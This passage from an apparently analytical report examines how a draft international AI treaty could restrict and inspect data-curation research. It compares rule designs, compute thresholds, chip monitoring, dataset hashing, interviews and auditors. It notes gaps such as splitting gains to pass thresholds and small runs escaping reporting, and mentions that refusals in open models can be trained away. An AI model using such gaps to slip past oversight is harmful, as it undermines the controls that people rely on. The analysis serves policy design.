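A method-based rule lists the kinds of work it restricts, as the earlier treaty text does with "data curation". Researchers know before they start whether they need permission, and officials can apply the rule without running experiments. It is hard to decide how specifically to describe each method. Scher and colleagues plan a whitelist of approved techniques for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Suppose it includes fastText classifiers. Li and colleagues gained 5.3 CORE points with that type of classifier just by changing the examples of good text. If the whitelist covers the whole type, developers can keep making gains like this one, but if it covers only one exact set of examples, they need permission for every small correction.

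Biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed to avoid particular experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, while other work continued. Scher and colleagues cite the conference as a precedent, but its approach is hard to apply to data curation, where no single experiment stands out as dangerous.

Drafters who prefer to measure the effect could restrict any method whose compute multiplier exceeds a set value, say 1.5. This is similar to "dramatically reduce", but with a number attached. Officials would have to fix the tests, the compute level and the old data used for comparison, because each can change the result. DCLM-Baseline's multiplier ranged from 1.0 on PIQA to 10.2 on ARC-Easy, so a researcher free to choose the tests could get a result above or below the limit. Noise can also change the result. Where scores rise ten points per tenfold increase in compute,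 a one-point error shifts a multiplier of 1.5 to about 1.2 or 1.9.

The measurement also comes too late to prevent the research, because a team has to build a filter before anyone can test it. Officials could still use a threshold to decide whether the team may publish the method or use it in a large run. But teams could get around the threshold by splitting one improvement into smaller ones. Two improvements by a factor of 1.4 would each pass, although together they are worth a factor of nearly 2. Officials could prevent this by comparing every new method with one fixed dataset, such as DCLM-Baseline as it stood when the agreement began.

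A rule based on purpose restricts research meant to raise general capability and permits the same technique for other ends. Article VIII's exemption for specific applications works this way. Such a rule suits techniques with many uses, but officials have to judge intentions, and a recipe written for one purpose often works for another. Participants in the online discussion of the draft considered tests that depend less on intentions, such as requiring researchers to declare a specific task or banning any system that works well when copied to another domain. Quality classifiers would be banned under the second test, since Gold and colleagues adapted the FineWeb-Edu method to German mainly by grading German pages.

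### Five cases under the three rules

The table applies each rule to five kinds of data work. The rule by method restricts all "data curation", the rule by multiplier uses a threshold of 1.5, and the rule by purpose restricts work meant to raise general capability.

| Case | By method | By multiplier | By purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine deduplication | Restricted unless whitelisted | Allowed | Allowed for privacy or accurate testing |
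| New quality classifier | Restricted | Depends on the tests and the text pool | Restricted |
| Learned mixture weights | Restricted | Depends on the old mixture | Restricted for general models |
| Filter for a low-resource language | Restricted | Depends on the language of the tests | Probably allowed |
| Filter that removes weapons-related text | Restricted | Probably allowed | Allowed |

Routine deduplication is the easiest case to classify. Its multiplier was about 1.08 in Lee and colleagues' experiments, far below any plausible threshold, and developers need it to protect privacy and keep test questions out of training text. Only the rule by method would restrict it, and a whitelist entry for exact matching and MinHash would prevent that. D4, with a multiplier of about 1.2, would also be allowed under a threshold of 1.5.

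The rules matter most for new quality classifiers, and a threshold can give inconsistent results for them. In the trial on tests that BETR hadn't targeted, its multiplier over DCLM-Baseline's classifier works out at roughly 1.2 on the lightly cleaned pool and 1.6 on Nemotron-CC. With a threshold of 1.5, officials would allow or restrict BETR depending on which collection of web text they tested it on.

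Drafters would first have to separate using a method for learning mixture weights from researching one. Every developer who trains on several sources chooses weights, even if only by keeping the defaults. Running DoReMi's published procedure on new sources looks like ordinary use, while inventing a method like RegMix-D looks like research. The measured effect of learned weights depends on the baseline. DoReMi's multiplier is about 2.2 over the Pile's default weights but would probably be close to 1 over Common Crawl pages alone. A rule based on purpose would restrict the invention of new weighting methods for general models, although there is little evidence that they add much to a good web dataset.

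A low-resource language is one with little text on the web. The first good filter for such a language might have a very large multiplier on tests in that language, because the old data was poor, and still leave the model much weaker in it than in English. Officials who want to limit the strongest abilities should therefore measure the multiplier in the model's best language, where it would probably be close to 1. The rule by purpose also allows the work, but less clearly, because a language isn't an application and a model that works in it can answer questions about anything. Article VIII's wording would probably allow the work too, since the work doesn't push a model towards superintelligent performance. Some techniques for stretching scarce text would also help English-language developers who had run out of good pages, but a near-optimal run under a cap of 10^24 FLOP wouldn't face that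 shortage.

A weapons filter removes text that could help someone build, for example, a biological weapon. Developers can also train a model to refuse questions about such weapons, but anyone who downloads an open model can train the refusals away. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering the pretraining data instead, to give open models safeguards that resist tampering. If a model was never trained on the text, an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, which is harder than recovering knowledge the model already has.

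A safety filter that removes a subject should have a multiplier near 1 on general tests, since it doesn't select better pages. Officials could check this by training small models with and without the filter. A result well above 1 would suggest that the developer had labeled a quality filter as a safety filter.

Article VIII has no exemption for safety research, so a weapons filter would be legal only because it meets neither of the size tests that would restrict it. Drafters who define the restriction by purpose should name safety filtering explicitly. They should also expect that a classifier good at finding weapons-related text to delete can be used to collect that text, a problem no rule about general capability can solve.

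None of the three rules gives sensible results in all five cases, so drafters would probably have to combine them. They could whitelist published, routine techniques, exempt safety filters and language work, and class new selection methods for general models as Controlled. Officials could then decide which Controlled methods to ban by measuring each one's multiplier against a fixed dataset.

### The case for restricting data research

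The main argument for a restriction is that the gains accumulate. At g = 3, Patel and Han's rate of 1.51× a year from data alone equals about four and a half months of progress every year. If an agreement stopped all other research, data work would still deliver an improvement as large as the transformer's (7.2×) in 4.8 years, and Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. To offset five years of these gains, regulators would have to lower the cap from 10^24 to about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and according to the draft, such a cluster takes two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. It would reach the lower cap in about three months.

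Patel and Han's rate comes from runs of 10^19 FLOP or less and from tests that favour the newer datasets, so it may be too high for runs near the cap. Slow gains are also easier to manage than sudden ones. Scher and colleagues concede that a perfectly steady decline would give plenty of warning, and under their draft the technical body could test models trained under the cap and adjust the thresholds. This process could track small improvements in data. But lowering the cap would also restrict people who train models for harmless reasons and haven't adopted the new data.

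Data research also takes little compute. Test runs like the FineWeb team's are too small to need approval under the draft's compute rules, so only a rule about research could stop such work. But that rule would govern what people study and publish rather than how they use expensive chips, and it would be much harder for inspectors to enforce.

The results also spread easily, because a developer who downloads DCLM-Baseline gets most of its benefit without repeating the research behind it. Governments can't recall a public dataset, which is a reason to act early. FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and the code and methods behind them are already public, so a ban now would affect only further gains, such as BETR's 1.8 over DCLM-Baseline. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut work on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If that is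 roughly right, a ban that missed many small projects could still slow the field a great deal.

### The case against restricting it

Opponents of a restriction can point out that the gains from selecting better pages from a fixed stock of web text are limited. When BETR was aimed at 39 benchmarks, it and DCLM-Baseline chose mostly different pages but scored almost the same. That may mean general-purpose selection is approaching a ceiling, in which case a restriction would prevent little. Supporters could reply that BETR gained a further factor of 1.8 by aiming at particular tests, and that developers could do the same for an ability that worries regulators. They could add that language models can rewrite web pages into new training text, which loosens the limit, though that is a better argument for restricting data generation than for restricting curation.

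The gains may also shrink as models grow, and nobody has published a comparison of filters on models as large as the cap would allow. If the multiplier is close to 1 at that scale, the restriction would be a burden with almost no benefit. Scher and colleagues argue for conservative limits elsewhere in the draft because nobody can predict when models become dangerous. Someone who accepts that reasoning would restrict first and relax the rule if tests at larger scale showed the gains shrinking.

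The broadest objection is that curation is ordinary engineering. Anyone who trains a language model has to choose text for it. If researchers can't study that choice, developers will still make it, but they will know less about what they are putting into their models. Scher and colleagues hope that the restrictions will do negligible harm outside AI, but accept that they may have to be fairly broad within it. One of their own precedents illustrates the harm a broad restriction can do. The United States used its arms-export rules to hold back the private development and use of cryptography until 1996, although businesses needed it for ordinary security.

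Exemptions can reduce this problem but not remove it, because safety work and capability work share tools. The appendix to *Deep Ignorance* includes prompts for a language model to rewrite a scientific document as a lecture or a multiple-choice exam. Su and colleagues built part of Nemotron-CC in a similar way. A team that builds a weapons filter under an exemption therefore learns much of what it needs to build a quality filter. How much this matters probably depends on what the team measures. If it checks only whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, it learns little about which pages raise general scores, but if it tunes the filter to recover lost benchmark points, it is doing the restricted work.

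These arguments all assume that people do the research. *The Closing Window* warns that restrictions focused on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could automate the work. Testing one filter after another on small models is likely to be among the first tasks automated. If that happens, a ban on data research would have to cover work that developers assign to AI systems as well as to staff.

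## What inspectors could see of data research

Officials can enforce a rule on data research only if they can find out who is doing it. Scher and colleagues rely mainly on monitoring training compute. Their draft rules would require developers to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, and to keep clusters of more than 16 H100s at monitored sites. Most published data experiments are too small to trigger either rule.

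### Single runs against the thresholds

The compute of each run is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In the FineWeb project, a short test run trained a model with 1.71 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens, which takes 6 × 1.71 × 10^9 × 2.8 × 10^10 = 2.9 × 10^20 FLOP, about a thirty-fifth of the reporting threshold. The table gives the same calculation for other experiments. Its last column shows how long each would take on 16 H100s at the speed Li and colleagues list for their 7-billion-parameter models (3,700 chip-hours for 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP).

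| Experiment | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Days on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 RegMix proxies together | 1 million each | 1 billion each | 3.1 × 10^18 | under 0.1 |
| Largest runs comparing the recipes and datasets of 2019–2025 | varied | varied | 1.0 × 10^19 | under 0.1 |
| FineWeb, short test run | 1.71 billion | 28 billion | 2.9 × 10^20 | 0.5 |
| FineWeb, long test run | 1.71 billion | 350 billion | 3.6 × 10^21 | 6 |
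| DCLM, 7B-1x | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 5.7 × 10^21 | 10 |
| BETR, largest run used for fitting curves | 6.6 billion | 152 billion | 6.0 × 10^21 | 10 |
| DCLM, 7B-2x | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 1.1 × 10^22 | 19 |
| BETR, long comparison | 6.7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.6 × 10^22 | 95 |
| DCLM, final model | 6.9 billion | 2.6 trillion | 1.1 × 10^23 | 180 |

Only the runs in the last three rows used more than 10^22 FLOP, and the DCLM run with 276 billion tokens exceeded that threshold by a tenth. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, all 583 runs behind the scaling curves fall below the threshold, and nine longer ones exceed it. Most of the public evidence on data curation therefore comes from runs that nobody would have had to report. The exceptions matter because they test whether a gain persists with longer training.

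Scher and colleagues assume faster training than the table does. They calculate that 16 H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, using 8-bit arithmetic and running at half their peak speed. At the DCLM speed, this takes 17 days. At either speed, a cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored can do most of the experiments in the table within two weeks.

### Totals for whole projects

Researchers rarely train just one model, and their projects use far more compute than any single run.

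| Project | What the total includes | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes and datasets of 2019–2025 | The grid of 49 models only | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| RegMix | Proxies, 64 test models and two models with 7 billion parameters | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| FineWeb | More than 70 test models | about 1.2 × 10^23 |
| DCLM | Final model and 416 baseline experiments | at least 1.2 × 10^23 |
| BETR | Curve-fitting runs, nine long runs and at least 27 others | about 9 × 10^23 |

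The proxies make up a tiny part of RegMix's total. Liu and colleagues used 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP to train the 64 models used to check the predictions, and 8.4 × 10^21 for two 7-billion-parameter models. The FineWeb figure is Penedo and colleagues' estimate of 80,000 H100 hours, converted to FLOP at the DCLM speed. The DCLM total assumes that all 416 baseline experiments were at the smallest scale, so the true figure is higher.

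BETR's nine long runs used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the curve-fitting runs used at most 2.5 × 10^23. Medium-sized runs that targeted single benchmarks or other collections, or measured the noise between repeated runs, used another 1.5 × 10^23 or more. In total, the project used nearly as much compute as the largest single run the draft would allow.

Whether officials may add runs together depends on the draft's definition of a training run, which includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters". Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as mixture weights. A search like RegMix's could therefore count as one run, though its proxies together would still fall far below the reporting threshold. A comparison of two filters is less clearly a hyperparameter search, and the draft gives no number for "large-scale". If officials counted everything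 in a project as one run, RegMix, FineWeb, DCLM and BETR would all have needed approval.

Lowering the threshold would not let inspectors see all data research. Officials would have to lower it about 35-fold to include FineWeb's short test runs. A single RegMix proxy takes 6 × 10^15 FLOP, about 14 seconds of work for one H100 at the DCLM speed. The current threshold is 1.7 million times higher. A rule that covered proxies of that size would also cover students' coursework.

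### What chip monitoring can establish

Larger projects would probably still take place at declared sites, because researchers don't want to wait. The FineWeb experiments would take about seven months on 16 H100s, but about a week on 500. Scher and colleagues list possible ways to monitor such sites, including cameras, power measurements, operator statements about each job, and rerunning some jobs to check those statements.

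Power measurements can show that chips are busy but not what text they are processing. An operator's statements could show that a site had trained 70 small models with the same design, which is how researchers usually compare datasets. Inspectors need the training text to rerun a training job, so reruns could give them access to datasets from small runs too. But the monitoring is meant to catch prohibited uses such as very large training runs, and the draft leaves the choice of methods to the technical body. The draft does not require inspectors to look at the data behind a permitted small run.

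Chip monitoring would also miss much of the filtering. The fastText classifiers used to build DCLM-Baseline and Ultra-FineWeb run on ordinary processors, and the draft's cluster limit applies to AI chips.

### Examining a declared dataset

Inspectors would see a lot more of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The developer must submit all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Staff of the technical body can examine the data at the training site or through a secure system, and they can refuse the run if the developer doesn't give them enough access. Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing.

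Inspectors could not read a large pretraining dataset in full, so they would have to use software and read samples. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^22 FLOP uses about 183 billion tokens, or roughly 137 billion English words. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about a thousand years to read them.

Software can estimate the mixture weights by measuring the share of text from each website or source. It can also compare the pages with those in public datasets such as DCLM-Baseline. Low overlap would suggest that the developer selected pages differently, but not that the selection was better, since models trained on very different selections can score almost the same.

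To find out whether the new data is better, inspectors would have to train models on it. One pair of models at DCLM's 7B-1x scale takes 7,400 H100 hours, more than the smallest reportable run would take (about 6,500). A pair at the 1B-1x scale takes 480 hours but would be weaker evidence about larger models. Measuring a compute multiplier takes even more hours, because inspectors need results at several amounts of compute.

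The data also doesn't show whether the developer spent a year testing alternative filters or downloaded a published recipe. Scher and colleagues require the training code, but it is unclear whether this includes the earlier programs that scored and removed pages.

The technical body's tests of finished models can reveal progress if one model scores well above others trained with the same compute. To attribute the progress to the data, officials would have to rule out a better model design or better training settings, for example by training the same model on older text.

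### Lists of approved methods

Inspectors would check the training code of monitored runs against the technical body's whitelist of approved techniques. This check would catch some methods for mixture weights but few filters. RegMix-D changes the mixture at five points during a run, so the training code has to include those changes. The developer would also have to report them, and the technical body approves small changes in advance. With DoReMi or RegMix, the developer sets the weights before the run, so the training code may contain only a list of numbers. A quality classifier filters the text before training, so the training code only reads the text that was kept.

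To cover filters, the technical body would have to approve datasets as well as techniques. Inspectors could then check a declared dataset by computing a hash for each document and comparing it with the hash of the approved copy. This would show whether the developer had used the approved text, whatever method had produced it. It would also create a lot of work, because developers regularly add new text, such as recent web pages, and would need a new approval each time unless the approved list covered a whole recipe for selecting it.

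Scher and colleagues would treat a novel method in a monitored run as evidence of restricted research. An unfamiliar dataset is weaker evidence because it doesn't establish who did the research or when. The team may have selected the text before the agreement took effect, or bought it from a supplier.

### Interviews, employment records and auditors

Article IX of the draft applies to people, so its tools don't depend on the size of a training run. Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers whose work is close to the restricted areas, explain the rules to them and impose penalties. The agency would also run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. That could matter for data work, because a developer trying only to remove spam might find that a new filtering rule improves scores a lot.

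The United States and China would interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work on related ones. The researcher's own government could supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct. An interviewer can ask why a team built a filter, what it compared the filter with and whether it tried others, none of which is visible in the finished data. Interviews could therefore reveal new data selection work at any scale. But interviewers can't be sure that an answer is complete, and an honest researcher might not know that choosing better examples for a classifier counts as restricted work.

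Interviewers also have to know whom to ask. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Data curation involves a wider group. DataComp-LM has authors from 23 institutions, many of them universities, while the FineWeb paper has eight, all at one company. Scher and colleagues put attendance at top AI conferences at about 70,000, which may be closer to the number of people who could do such work.

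Monitoring employment would show where experienced researchers work and when they move. Scher and colleagues compare it to a 1994 programme that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. Employment information is weak evidence about data research, because the same job can include both routine cleaning and the design of new filters. Inspectors might have reason to interview a company that hires several people who have published on data selection, but the hiring doesn't show what they do there.

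Embedded auditors would see the most. Under the draft, the United States and China would provide auditors to selected organisations, such as former AI research companies or projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research. An auditor with access to experiment records could see which versions of the data a team tried, how each scored and what the team changed next. From these records, the auditor could tell whether the team was applying a known recipe or searching for a better one. But auditors can't cover every university group, and their findings provide no evidence about organisations without auditors.

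The draft also protects people who report prohibited research, including by offering them asylum. A colleague's report could start an investigation into a project of any size, if the colleague recognises the work as prohibited.

### The costs of inspection

Penedo and colleagues write that developers often treat their curation methods as trade secrets. Inspection would expose those secrets to officials from two governments whose companies compete. Scher and colleagues try to limit the damage by requiring that access be supervised and logged, and by barring inspectors from removing storage devices or data. They also want to protect personal, medical and banking information in the training text. Yet Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives or generates to the United States and China unfiltered. That seems hard to reconcile with keeping a company's data private from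 a rival country.

Controls on copying also protect the training text better than the recipe for selecting and mixing it. An inspector can't carry away a trillion tokens, but could remember the 17 numbers in RegMix's mixture or which examples of good text DCLM used.

Ordinary developers would face delays as well as exposure. DCLM's 276-billion-token run would take about 29 hours on 256 H100s, much less than a one-week wait for approval. Each of the nine long BETR runs would need approval unless the technical body accepted them as a group. The body could exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, or presume approval for them. That would help a hospital training a specialised model more than a small company training a general one.

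A wider ban on data research would also reduce open documentation, since the draft prohibits publishing Banned research. Details of training data are already scarce. Li and colleagues note that the developers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma released their models but not their training sets. The DCLM and FineWeb teams published their data, code and models, and the DCLM team also released tools for finding test questions in training text. Without public training text, outsiders couldn't have searched OLMo's data for leaked MMLU questions or measured how a filter affects informal English.

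If researchers couldn't publish, officials would lose information too. Papers give them the size of each experiment, the filters a team tried and the scores each one reached. Without papers, inspectors would have to piece this together from interviews and site records, and no outside group could check the results.
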